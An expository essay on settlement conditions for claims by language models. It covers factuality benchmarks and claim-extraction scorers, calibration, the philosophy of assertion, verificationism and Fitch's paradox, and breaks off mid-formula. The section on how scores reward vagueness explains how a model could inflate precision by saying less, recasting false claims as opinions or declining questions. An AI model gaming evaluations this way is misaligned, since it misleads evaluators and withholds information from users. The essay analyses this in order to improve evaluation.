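# Which assertions of AI systems can be checked: settlement conditions for claims

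## What it takes for a claim to be settled

Some of the claims language models make are false. To find out how many, researchers run evaluations. They ask a model questions and compare its answers with ones they already accept as correct. This works only if someone can find an accepted answer, which is usually easy for a date or a name. For a general statement or a prediction with no deadline, it can be hard to say what would count as finding the answer. Philosophers and logicians were working on this problem long before language models existed.

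### Seven assertions about one program

In this invented example, a user asks a language model about a program that reads files of a certain format. The format sets no limit on a file's length, so there are infinitely many valid files (those that obey its rules). Six of the assertions below come from the model's first answer, and C comes from a second run, in which the user asked the same model the same question. In B, C and D, "it" means version 3.2.

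- A. "Version 3.2 came out on 14 May 2024." The publisher's release page carries a date, which either is 14 May 2024 or is not. One look at one page is enough, and the answer will be the same next year.
- B. "Some valid file makes it crash." A single crashing file would show this true. A tester who has opened a million files without a crash has not shown it false, because the next file may do it.
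- C. "No valid file makes it crash." Here one crash shows the claim false, and the million uneventful files leave it open. Only a proof about the program's code could cover every file at once, and for most programs nobody has one.
- D. "Fewer than one valid file in 1,000 makes it crash." The rate depends on which files one counts, since the files that users open and the files that a tester generates at random may give very different figures. Even after the evaluator has fixed the collection, a sample from it makes the claim only more or less probable, because a lucky draw can miss the files that crash.
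- E. "Programs written in this language are more reliable." The sentence contains no "all" or "most", so one unreliable program does not refute it, and it is unclear how many would. Nor is there any mention of what the programs are more reliable than, or of how to measure reliability.
- F. "A better program will eventually replace it." "Eventually" has no last day, so no date will come on which an evaluator can mark the prediction wrong. "Better" is a further gap: two people could watch the same replacement happen and disagree over whether it counted.
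- G. "I am 90% sure of that." This gives a degree of confidence in some other claim, and "that" might be F alone or the whole answer. Whichever it is, a single outcome cannot show that 90% was the wrong number, because claims held at 90% ought to fail one time in ten.

B and C contradict each other, so exactly one of them is true. Anyone can tell without opening a file that the model has been wrong at least once, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which claim is false.

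### The parts of a settlement condition

Unlike the others, A has an obvious settlement condition. A settlement condition is a statement, made in advance, of which observations or proofs would count as showing a claim true and which would count as showing it false. It specifies what is claimed, what evidence counts, who applies the condition, and by when. The person or system that applies the condition and declares the result is the resolver. A claim is settled once its condition has been met, whether the result is true or false.

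For A, an evaluator might write that the publisher first offered version 3.2 for download on 14 May 2024, in the publisher's local time. The evidence is the date on the release page, or on an archived copy if the page is gone. A is true if that date is 14 May 2024 and false otherwise. The evaluator is the resolver and reads the page before marking the answer. It matters that the rule is written before the resolver sees the answer, because a resolver who chooses the evidence afterwards can usually find a source that matches the answer.

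Forecasters have long written such rules, since they cannot score a prediction without them. On Metaculus, a website where people put probabilities on future events, every question needs "resolution criteria", which set how and when the question will resolve, according to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*. An example in Metaculus' *QUESTION TEMPLATE*, from April 2020, is about how many people would file for unemployment in the United States before 11 March 2021. The question resolves using the last figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics before that date, or a published *New York Times* article if the Bureau's data become unavailable. If neither gives a clear result, the question "resolves ambiguously", so a claim can have a settlement condition and still end up unsettled.

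An older example comes from mathematics. In June 1908 the Royal Society of Sciences in Göttingen offered 100,000 marks, from the will of Paul Wolfskehl, to the first person to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The notice *Prix Wolfskehl* (1908) contains nearly everything a settlement condition needs. The evidence had to be a proof published in a periodical or in a book on sale, and the society refused manuscripts. The society itself was the resolver, with complete freedom of decision. It would wait at least two years after publication before awarding the prize, so that mathematicians in Germany and abroad could judge whether the proof was correct. Simon Singh's book on the theorem records a further rule, quoted on the web page *Wolfskehl Prize*, that closed the contest on 13 September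 2007. However, the prize was only for a proof, and the notice does not cover the evidence that would have shown the theorem false, namely three positive whole numbers and an exponent greater than 2 that satisfy the equation.

### True, meaningful, supported, settled

The same theorem shows the difference between four things that people often confuse. In the spring of 1993, it was meaningful, since anyone who knows what a power is can understand what it rules out. Andrew Wiles, who eventually proved it, had first read of it at the age of ten. It was also true, as his proof later established, and had been true throughout the centuries when nobody could prove it. Evidence supported it, since mathematicians had confirmed it for every prime exponent below four million. But it was not settled, because a larger exponent might still have failed, and no number of confirmed exponents met the society's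 condition.

Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. By September mathematicians had found an error in it, which he repaired a year later, and the corrected version appeared in 1995. The Daily Telegraph's *The Wolfskehl Prize* recounts that the society awarding the prize then waited the two years its rules required and paid him in 1997. If its rule had been to pay on announcement, it would have rewarded a faulty proof and treated a true theorem as settled on bad evidence.

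Truth, meaningfulness, support and settlement are four different properties of a claim. A claim is true if it matches how things are, whether or not anyone knows it. It is meaningful if it says something that could be true or false, though the logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s also required that it be possible to verify. Support comes in degrees and can grow or shrink with new evidence. Settlement is relative to a condition that somebody wrote, and it is the only one of the four that has a date. After a million files without a counterexample, Assertion C may be meaningful, true and well supported, as the theorem was in 1993, but an evaluator would still not be justified in recording it as correct.

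Settlement can even go against the truth. The forum post *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question resolved "no". Whether that was a mistake depends on what the question was for. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* separates questions about what a source will announce from questions about what is actually the case. Metaculus assumes the second kind by default, unless the question's writer stresses otherwise. An evaluator has the same choice with A, which could concern the day of release or the date on a web page. The two will nearly always agree, so the difference is easy to overlook.

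### What an evaluation compares

Most tests of factual accuracy keep to claims like A. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions whose rules for question writers make the answers easy to settle. Each question had to have a single answer, so writers asked "which city" instead of "where", which could have several correct answers. The answer could not change over time, a web page had to support it, and a second person working independently had to reach the same answer. A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Cortex* (2026) still uses this scheme, giving its marking model the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer and asking for one of the same three grades.

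Even here, some answers did not stay settled. When a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues traced 2.8% of the replies to real faults in the data, including reputable sources that disagreed about the date Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. A later revision, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), cut the set to 1,000 questions. Most of the cuts concerned duplicates, publishers' wishes and the balance of topics, but the revisers removed 101 questions while reconciling conflicting sources and another 44 while setting acceptable ranges for numerical answers.

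The stored answer, then, is a stand-in for the truth, and an evaluation measures agreement with the stand-in. *DeepFact* (2026), which concerns programs that check the claims in long research reports, puts this in symbols. Let yᵢʰ be the label that a human expert gave to claim i, and ŷᵢ the label that the program gives. The usual score is the share of the N claims on which the two match:

score = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢʰ]

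where 1[…] counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The true label, yᵢ*, does not occur in the formula. For release dates this hardly matters, because experts seldom get them wrong. It matters a good deal for claims that take a search through dozens of papers, where even experts overlook things.

A reference answer also doesn't include every true detail. Suppose the reference for A is "14 May 2024" and the model replies "14 May 2024, a Tuesday". The weekday is right, but the reference does not include it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two rules for such a case. Under "reference faithfulness", an answer fails if any claim in it goes beyond what the reference supports, so this answer fails. Under "factual correctness", an answer fails only if some part contradicts the reference or is a specific claim that is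 untrue, so this answer passes. The two rules give the same result for a correct answer with nothing added, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail added, but different results when the added detail is true.

Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers for factual correctness, looking beyond the reference where necessary, and compared these labels with those of automated markers. The automated labels often differed from the person's and from one another. Many markers were biased in one direction, and those that in effect applied the faithfulness rule tended to mark correct answers wrong. Rewording the instructions to ask for factual correctness brought the automated labels closer to the human ones for most pairings of marking model and answering model. This is good evidence that part of the disagreement came from an unstated settlement condition rather than from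 weak markers.

### Confidence, and why it needs settled claims

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its answer being right, given as a percentage or a number from 0 to 1. An evaluator can ask the model for it directly, which produces statements like G, or ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Wei and colleagues did both, asking each question 100 times for the second method. A model that answered B on half its runs and C on the other half would have low confidence by the second method, whatever percentage it stated.

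A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that three quarters of the claims it makes with 75% confidence are true. Wei and colleagues compared the calibration of four OpenAI models in 2024. The models were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but they consistently overstated their confidence.

An evaluator can measure calibration only on claims that have been settled. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 200 claims, and an evaluator settles 140 of them, of which 126 are true. The model is perfectly calibrated on those 140. The other 60 resemble F and remain unsettled. If all 60 are false, 63% of the 200 claims are true; if all 60 are true, 93% are. The evaluator can't tell from the 140 results where the real share lies in that range without some reason to think the unsettled claims are like the settled ones, because claims that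 are hard to settle are not a random selection.

### Whether a language model asserts anything

Speaking of seven "assertions" assumes a disputed point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an account of assertion describes what a speaker does in asserting something. Producing a true sentence is not enough. In an example from *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024), somebody who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone has asserted nothing.

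Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that language models do not make assertions. To assert, a speaker must produce outputs with a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and those it interacts with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to continue text does not meet the first requirement. Further training for correctness may fix that, but the resulting model is still not open to sanction. Williams and Bayne give the reasoning behind this: listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. A thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints meets the first two conditions, but few would say that it makes assertions. It has no interests that a loss of credibility could harm, and Butlin and Viebahn see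 little reason to think that present chatbots have any.

Williams and Bayne take the objection seriously but draw a milder conclusion. They would class chatbots as "proto-asserters", like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day and who meets the conditions for assertion only in part. They also point out that Butlin and Viebahn don't explain what it means to have interests, beyond suggesting that it would probably take consciousness or caring about something. The dispute depends largely on that question, which fact-checking can't answer. Philosophers still disagree about whether chatbots can assert; the survey of the debate in *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) includes both outright denials and the view that assertion may be one of the few speech acts chatbots can perform.

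An evaluator can check claims while this dispute continues, because truth and falsity belong to a sentence's content and the dispute is about the act of uttering it. If someone says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" only to test a microphone, the sentence is still true, and anyone who overhears it can look it up. Moore's paradox shows the same division. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, while a pupil reading it aloud from a worksheet does nothing odd. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested such sentences on 12 language models. The models rated reading them aloud as more acceptable than asserting them, by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not.

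Of the seven assertions, only G raises a problem here, because it is about the speaker. If the model has no beliefs, then "I am 90% sure", read literally, describes a state that does not exist. But an evaluator can still test calibration by treating the 90% as a number the model has attached to another claim and counting how often claims with that number turn out to be true.

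## Picking out the checkable claims in a model's answer

SimpleQA avoids sentences like E, F and G by asking only questions that have one short answer. Most people ask models for more than that and get several paragraphs that mix dates with opinions, advice and guesses. Before an evaluator can score such an answer, somebody has to decide which parts to score.

Researchers mostly follow one procedure and use language models for most of the work. They split the answer into claims, restore the context each claim lost when it was separated from its paragraph, and drop the claims that no evidence could decide. Then they search for evidence on the rest, label each claim, and combine the labels into a score.

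### Where the filter came from

FActScore and SAFE, two early methods for checking model answers, had no step for dropping claims that evidence could not decide, though later methods added one. FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, split biographies written by models into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and compared them all with Wikipedia. SAFE, from 2024, reused FActScore's splitting instructions but checked claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. It also added steps to clarify vague references and remove irrelevant claims.

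For biographies this does little harm, but Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that it works poorly on other kinds of text. An explanation of plant pigments may contain the sentence "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape", which lowers the model's score when the search finds no evidence for it. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly prove true or false. They call these claims "verifiable", but logicians use that word more narrowly, so "checkable" is the safer term for the looser sense.

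VeriScore defines a checkable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place and identity a reader needs to tell what it is about. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993" describes an event, and a sentence placing a town in Massachusetts describes a state of affairs. VeriScore skips advice, fiction and opinion. Human raters complained about some of the claims that SAFE extracted, including "I am 1000% better", "All My Sons has key themes" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". The last one does describe a single event, and the speaker's family could probably settle it. It fits the definition, which concerns the form of a sentence, but the raters' complaint concerns whether a search engine can find public evidence for it.

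To test the extraction, Song and colleagues had VeriScore and SAFE each list the claims in 120 texts from eight collections. Three raters picked the list with the most checkable and the least uncheckable content. They chose SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 comparisons, and 19 of those choices were marginal. This is convincing evidence that VeriScore's lists contained less uncheckable content. However, the researchers had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, and that check might have removed some of what the raters disliked. The result is less convincing about whether the lists missed checkable facts, because raters notice a stray opinion more easily than a missing fact.

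VeriScore is slow because it handles each sentence and then each claim separately. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, report that an answer of 14 sentences takes about 60 calls to models and search engines, or 100 seconds. They trained a small model on VeriScore's output to extract and label all the claims in one pass, which made the process 6.6 times as fast. They also added the missing condition to the definition, that reliable external sources must be able to confirm the claim, and excluded personal experiences and hypotheticals. For individual answers, the new scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80, where 1 would be perfect. But the two methods produced the same claim with the same label in only about two thirds of cases. Because the small model was trained on VeriScore's output, these figures measure how well it imitates VeriScore, not how accurate it is.

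### Splitting the answer and restoring context

Splitting an answer into claims has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which divides into one claim for each state but can be split further, down to "California exists". Song and colleagues' raters saw SAFE turn a remark about one museum into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. Each fragment counts in the final score, so a single true remark can be credited several times.

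The sentences in the running example are short, and only F is worth splitting, into "Another program will replace it" and "The replacement will be better". The split helps because the vague word "better" then appears only in the second claim.

A claim taken out of its paragraph may no longer make sense. FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography without recording whose credits they were. Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, Claimify, rewrites each sentence so that it stands alone and puts inferred words in brackets. B would become "Some valid file makes [version 3.2 of the program] crash". The brackets show the evaluator that the model may not have meant exactly this.

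Metropolitansky and Larson argue that a detail missing from an extracted claim matters only if adding it would change the verdict. In their example, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find that he opposes regulating something else, and the checker will call a true report false.

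Sometimes the context doesn't settle what a sentence means. Claimify then discards the whole sentence unless a group of readers would probably agree on one reading. In F, "it" could mean version 3.2, which the publisher will presumably replace within a year or so, or the program as a whole. Most readers would take it to mean the program, so Claimify keeps F. It discards G because the meaning of "that" stays unclear.

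E is harder to catch because it leaves out information rather than using a phrase with two readings. An extractor can fill in "this language" if the user named the language, but no context shows what the programs are more reliable than. Metropolitansky and Larson admit that Claimify can miss such gaps, and give the example "The unemployment rate decreased in California", which has no time period. D also has a gap, since it leaves out which collection of files the rate refers to.

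### How well extractors tell the two kinds apart

A single sentence often mixes checkable and uncheckable content, so Metropolitansky and Larson score extractors on smaller pieces, which they call elements. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has three elements, of which only the numbers of stars and stripes are checkable. An extractor that returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" correctly identifies the sentence as factual, but it gets no credit for "element-level coverage" because it keeps the uncheckable element and loses both checkable ones.

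Claimify and three other extractors were run on answers from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web. One of the three, DnD, uses a single instruction to split sentences and restore context.

| Extractor | Claims extracted | Checkable elements kept | Uncheckable elements left out | Elements handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 87.6% | 88.8% | 87.9% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 92.2% | 19.5% | 76.9% |
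| SAFE | 22,786 | 87.4% | 26.2% | 74.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 56.1% | 96.9% | 64.7% |

VeriScore's row supports the doubt about its human study. It excludes almost everything uncheckable, but in doing so it also loses 44% of the checkable elements. When Metropolitansky and Larson removed Claimify's filter, its results fell further than when they removed the step for ambiguous sentences, so the filter accounts for much of its lead. They designed both Claimify and the measure used to evaluate it, and a language model identified the elements, but they inspected 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of the coverage judgements.

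People also disagree about what is checkable. Three annotators who knew the field sorted the Copilot sentences by whether they contained a factual claim. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 in a first practice round and 0.72 after they discussed their differences. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), experts rated extracted claims on five qualities, including checkability, and all three agreed in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on the quality. Agreement seems harder to reach on scientific claims. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues report in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) that their annotators struggled to agree on which ones were worth checking. Models also make mistakes in sorting claims. In *DEER* (2025), a test of research reports written by AI systems,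 a model separated claims that needed outside evidence from other claims with a score of 79 out of 100 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed claims and wrongly included ones.

### One set of criteria, tested

Some researchers write the criteria out and have a model apply them. A much-used set comes from FactBench, a collection of 1,000 questions that Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, drew from real conversations with chatbots. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, reuse its instructions for judging checkability and print them in full. The judging model sees only the claim and must not look for evidence. It applies roughly these rules:

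- The claim must be specific, with every person, thing and event identified.
- It must be objective. Evaluative words such as "suitable" disqualify it unless they imply something measurable.
- It must be about the past or the present. Speculation about the future fails unless the claim itself states a condition.
- A conditional claim, of the form "if X were to happen, then Y would occur", passes.

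F fails the third rule, which seems right. But "Version 3.3 will come out before 1 April 2027" also fails it, even though anyone will be able to settle that claim on that date by reading the release page. Forecasting websites consist of such questions. The rule makes sense for an evaluator who needs a score this week, but it tests whether evidence exists yet, which has little to do with whether the claim is checkable.

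The fourth rule errs in the other direction, by admitting conditional claims that may never be checkable. "If the publisher were to rewrite the program in another language, it would crash less often" passes, though nobody will observe the result if the publisher never rewrites it. One approved example in the instructions is that the price of gold could drop if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. The word "could" makes this nearly impossible to refute, because even if the price stayed level, it could have dropped. The stated reason for admitting conditionals is that a judge can assess their logical consistency and plausibility, but a claim can be consistent and plausible and still be false. Even F becomes more acceptable as "If the publisher stops updating it, a better program will eventually replace it", although "eventually" still sets no deadline.

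The second rule leaves a lot to the judge, as E shows. "More reliable" is evaluative and has no stated measure, so E should fail. Yet the instructions allow "more viable" where it suggests a measurable tendency, and a judge could say the same of "more reliable". C passes as easily as A because it is specific, objective and in the present tense, and none of the rules addresses the fact that an evaluator would have to check infinitely many files.

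These choices affect training as well as scores, because Liu and Wang use the criteria while training a model to write long answers. They give a fixed penalty to any answer that falls below their threshold for checkability. This penalty discourages dated forecasts but not untestable conditionals.

### No evidence found, or none possible

VeriScore uses each surviving claim as a search query and reads up to ten results. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims, and they found 55% supported, 42% inconclusive, and only nine, under 3%, contradicted by the evidence. Because so few were contradicted, VeriScore combines contradicted and inconclusive claims under one label, "unsupported". Of the 144 unsupported claims in that sample, 128 had some part that the search results neither supported nor contradicted, and the results conflicted on another seven.

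The merger has an absurd result for B and C. Unless some user has posted a crashing file, a search will find nothing on either, so both will count as unsupported even though one of them must be true.

The checking procedure in FactBench has a third label, "undecidable", for claims that the search results neither support nor contradict. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues list several causes. The claim may be accurate but lack context or rest on outdated information, current web searches may not reach the evidence, or the claim may combine known facts in a plausible way that no source confirms. Wording also affects the label. The larger of two Llama models from Meta received more undecidable labels than the smaller, and when the researchers read 30 of the cases where the two differed most, they found that the larger model used words such as "solid" and "well-known" more often. It called a handbook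 "a solid foundation" for learning an operating system, which the procedure labelled undecidable, while the smaller model called the same book a guide to the basics, which was labelled "supported". A separate classifier classified 9.4% of the larger model's statements as subjective, against 7.5% of the smaller model's. This small gap probably explains only part of the difference in undecidable labels.

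A claim may be "undecidable" because the search failed to find evidence that exists or might turn up later, or because nothing could count as evidence. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) labels the first kind "NotEnoughInfo" and uses "Unevaluable" for opinions and other statements that are neither true nor false. If one annotator finds evidence and another doesn't, the paper uses the label from the annotator who found it, which is sensible because failing to find evidence is only a weak sign that none exists. Two other people relabelled 50 claims and agreed with the original labels on 94% of them, but they were given the passage that the first annotators had used. Their agreement therefore shows that people interpret the same evidence similarly, but not that they would have found the same evidence.

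B belongs under "NotEnoughInfo", because a tester may find a crashing file tomorrow. No search will help with E until someone fills in what it leaves out. An evaluator who wants to test calibration has to keep G, because it is the only sentence that gives the model's confidence. Labeling G "Unevaluable" and dropping it would be consistent with FactBench's procedure, which sets aside statements about the answer or its author before any search begins.

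### How the score rewards vagueness

Suppose the search finds the release page for A and nothing on the other five sentences of the model's first answer. Without a filter, the answer scores one out of six, or 17%. If the filter removes E, F and G, the answer scores one out of three, or 33%. If the model had written only A, it would have scored 100%.

Precision is the share of scored claims that are supported, and a model can raise it by saying less. Suppose an answer makes ten specific claims, such as dates and version numbers, and seven are true. Its precision is 70%. If the model replaces all ten with two vague but true ones, that the program "has had several releases" and "runs on common computers", precision rises to 100%, but the reader loses seven true facts. If a filter removes opinions before scoring, the model can also reach 100% by rewording its three false claims as opinions, which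 leaves only the seven true claims to be scored.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) re-examined five methods of training models to be more factual in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* One of them, KnowRL, rewards a model for declining to answer rather than answering wrongly. On SimpleQA, the trained model's score rose from 2.00 to 5.71, but the model declined most of the questions, and the metric excluded refusals.

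The usual remedy is to add recall, a measure of how much an answer covers. VeriScore follows SAFE in dividing the number of supported claims by a target number K, with a ceiling of 1, and combining the result with precision:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With K set at 10, three possible answers compare as follows.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
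| Ten precise claims, seven true | 100% × 7/10 = 70% | 70% | 0.70 |
| Two vague claims, both true | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Ten vague claims, all true | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Recall of this kind lowers the scores of short answers, and a long vague answer still scores higher than a precise one. The target, K, also shifts, because VeriScore sets it at the median number of claims in the answers being compared. If every model wrote only two vague claims, K would fall to 2 and they would all score 1.00. VeriFastScore's version is weaker still, because it counts unsupported checkable claims towards recall as well as supported ones. The precise answer's three errors would then help raise its score to 0.82.

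FactBench's score, on which lower is better, penalizes vagueness somewhat. It adds the number of unsupported claims to half the number of undecidable ones, then divides by the square root of the number of checkable claims. The precise answer scores 3/√10, or 0.95. An answer consisting of two claims too vague to decide scores 1/√2, or 0.71, which is still better.

A stronger remedy is to fix in advance what a good answer should contain. *VeriFact* (2025) criticises K for being the same for every question, and measures recall against a list of reference facts. *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights such facts by importance. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) deals with briefings on motor races, where telemetry supplies the facts, so an answer that leaves most of them out loses marks. "Has had several releases" would not match a reference fact that gives a date. But somebody has to compile the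 list, and most questions have no source like telemetry to supply the facts. A list would also help with padding. When Amatya and colleagues removed true but irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers.

Liu and Wang instead add 1 point for each true claim during training and subtract 0.6 points for every claim, true or false. Making a claim therefore raises the expected score only if the claim has a better than 60% chance of being true. The ten precise claims, seven of them true, score 7 − 6 = 1 point, and the two vague ones score 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the answer that is more precise in the everyday sense scores slightly higher. Ten vague true claims would score 4, and only the rule on specificity prevents a model from scoring well that way.

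A vague claim can be appropriate. If a model has high confidence in the month but not the day, it should write "May 2024". In *Factuality on Demand* (2026), researchers trained a model to leave out its least certain details until the answer met a required level of accuracy. At the strictest setting, 23.6% of its answers contained only confirmed facts, which the comparison methods never achieved. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes making uncertain details less specific instead of removing them, with a threshold that sets the trade-off between detail and reliability. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) similarly aims for the most precise wording of each claim that the evidence justifies, but warns that the technique could make weak systems look trustworthy "through vagueness alone". It recommends reporting how much specificity an answer has kept alongside how many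 of its claims have support. In such a report, "May 2024" would lose a little specificity for the missing day, and "has had several releases" would lose nearly all of it.

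## Sorting claims by what finite evidence can show

FactBench's criteria for checkable claims accept both A and C without distinguishing between them, so an evaluator who relies on them may mark C correct after a long run of uneventful tests. Before testing a claim, it helps to know whether finite evidence could show only that it is true, only that it is false, either, or neither.

### Two definitions

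The logical positivists needed a similar classification for a more ambitious purpose. They wanted to separate statements of fact from nonsense, and proposed that a statement has factual meaning only if observation could verify it. A. J. Ayer argued for a version of this in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). A lecture handout on the book, *Verificationism* (2011), slightly widens one of his terms to give two definitions:

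- A statement is conclusively verifiable if some set of observation statements entails it.
- A statement is conclusively falsifiable if some set of observation statements entails that it is false.

An observation statement reports something that somebody could observe. A set of these statements entails a claim if the claim cannot be false while they are all true. The set has to be finite, because nobody can make infinitely many observations. "This file is valid, and version 3.2 crashed on it" entails B, so B is conclusively verifiable. The same statement entails that C is false, but no finite list of files that opened normally entails C. In general, when the number of cases is unlimited, observation can verify a "some" claim but not falsify it, and can falsify an "all" claim but not verify it.

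The definitions concern observations that somebody could make in principle. Ayer's example was the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could take him there to look, but he knew which observations would settle it. Similarly, a fact-checker who searches the web and finds nothing often knows which observations would settle a claim but can't make them.

Ayer himself doubted that observation could conclusively falsify a general claim, because an observation contradicts the claim only together with further assumptions. A crash refutes C only if the file was valid and the tester's computer was not at fault. The handout questions his argument, but the practical point is sound and applies equally to verifying B. An evaluator can account for such assumptions in the settlement condition, for instance by requiring that the crash happen again on a second computer.

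### When "all" covers a list

Some "all" claims can be verified. Nielsen (2015), in *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality*, explains Karl Popper's 1930s distinction between "all stones that anyone throws follow a parabola" and "all the throws measured so far followed a parabola". Popper called the first claim strictly universal. The second is numerically universal, because it covers a finite class that could be listed, and so amounts to a series of statements about single throws. Formal logic writes both as "for every x, if x is F then x is G".

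C covers an unlimited number of files. "None of the 4,000 files in the publisher's test collection makes it crash" has the same grammar, but a tester can check it by opening all 4,000. The wording doesn't always show which kind of claim a speaker intends. As Nielsen points out, Popper thought that we usually have to tell from context. If a support engineer tells a customer that no file makes the program crash, the engineer may mean only that nobody has reported one.

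Popper distinguished the two by whether the claim needs a proper name, or a word like "this" or "today", to pick out what it is about. That criterion works badly here because C contains a name, "version 3.2", and still covers infinitely many files. An evaluator does better to ask whether anyone could list the cases. Even a finite list can be too long to use. If the format limited files to 1,000 bytes, the number of possible files could have more than 2,400 digits, so C would be verifiable in principle but not in practice.

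### Why verifiability failed as a test of meaning

If only verifiable statements have meaning, the laws of science are meaningless, as Ayer recognized. He noted that no finite series of observations can establish with certainty that arsenic is poisonous or that all men are mortal. Popper raised the same objection using "all swans are white", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He also objected that the verifiability criterion counts "unicorns exist" as scientific, although nobody could show it to be false.

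The criterion also has a problem with negation. "There is at least one red swan" is verifiable and "no swan is red" is not, so the criterion would make the first meaningful and its denial meaningless. Likewise, it would make the model's assertion of B meaningful and its assertion of C meaningless, even though C only denies B and nobody can understand one without understanding the other. Using falsifiability as the test of meaning instead would only reverse the result, making C meaningful and B meaningless.

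One could accept any statement that is either verifiable or falsifiable. This admits B and C but still excludes many sentences that combine "all" with "some". *Verificationism* gives the example "For every question, there is an answer". No observations can verify it, because nobody can go through all the questions. Falsifying it would require finding a question and establishing that nothing answers it, which is also an endless search.

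Ayer responded by proposing a much weaker test. A statement had meaning if, together with other premises, it yielded an observation statement that those premises did not yield alone. Isaiah Berlin noticed that every sentence passes this test. For example, "The Absolute is lazy" parodies the metaphysics that the positivists wanted to exclude. Combined with the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, then this is red", it yields "This is red", which the premise alone does not. Ayer restricted the permitted premises in his second edition of 1946, but the logician Alonzo Church proved that any sentence could still pass, as long as there are three observation statements none of which entails another.

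### Fitch's argument

Someone might give up the test of meaning and still hold that every truth is one that somebody could come to know. Frederic Fitch published an argument against this in 1963. He had it from an anonymous referee of 1945, who turned out to be Church. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002), the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that every truth can be known by somebody at some time.
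2. Suppose also that there is a truth, p, that nobody ever knows.
3. Then "p is true and nobody ever knows p" is itself a truth, so by step 1 somebody could know it.
4. Anyone who knew it would know both halves. Knowing the first half means knowing p. Knowing the second half means that it is true, so that nobody knows p. This is a contradiction, so nobody could know the whole.
5. Steps 1 and 2 therefore cannot both hold. If every truth can be known, then every truth is in fact known by somebody at some time.

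Almost nobody accepts that every truth is known. Suppose a disk burned before anyone counted the files on it. The number of files was either even or odd, but nobody will ever know which.

One reply is to adopt intuitionistic logic, which does not allow one to infer a statement from the denial of its denial. This blocks the last step, because "no truth is unknown" then no longer implies "every truth is known". Most philosophers find this reply unsatisfying on its own, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and they have not agreed on whether or where the proof goes wrong. Nobody could know the combined statement in step 3, but p itself may be an ordinary claim that somebody could have settled by counting the files. The argument gives an evaluator a reason not to assume that every true claim can be settled, but it doesn't help find the ones that can't.

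### What probability can rescue

Leitgeb (2023), in *Vindicating the verifiability criterion*, saves much of the positivists' idea by dropping the requirement of certainty, as some positivists had already done. Evidence confirms a claim if it raises the claim's probability and disconfirms it if it lowers the probability. On Leitgeb's account, a sentence is meaningful if some evidence would confirm or disconfirm it. Anything that makes C more probable makes B less probable, so the two have the same status under this criterion.

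Leitgeb derives this from a theory in linguistics on which the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to the beliefs of someone who accepts it. A sentence X is then meaningful, relative to a stock of sentences that people already understand, if learning X would change the probability of some sentence Y in the stock. Write P(Y | X) for the probability of Y if X is true. As long as X and Y both have probabilities above 0,

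P(Y | X) > P(Y) exactly when P(X and Y) > P(X) × P(Y) exactly when P(X | Y) > P(X)

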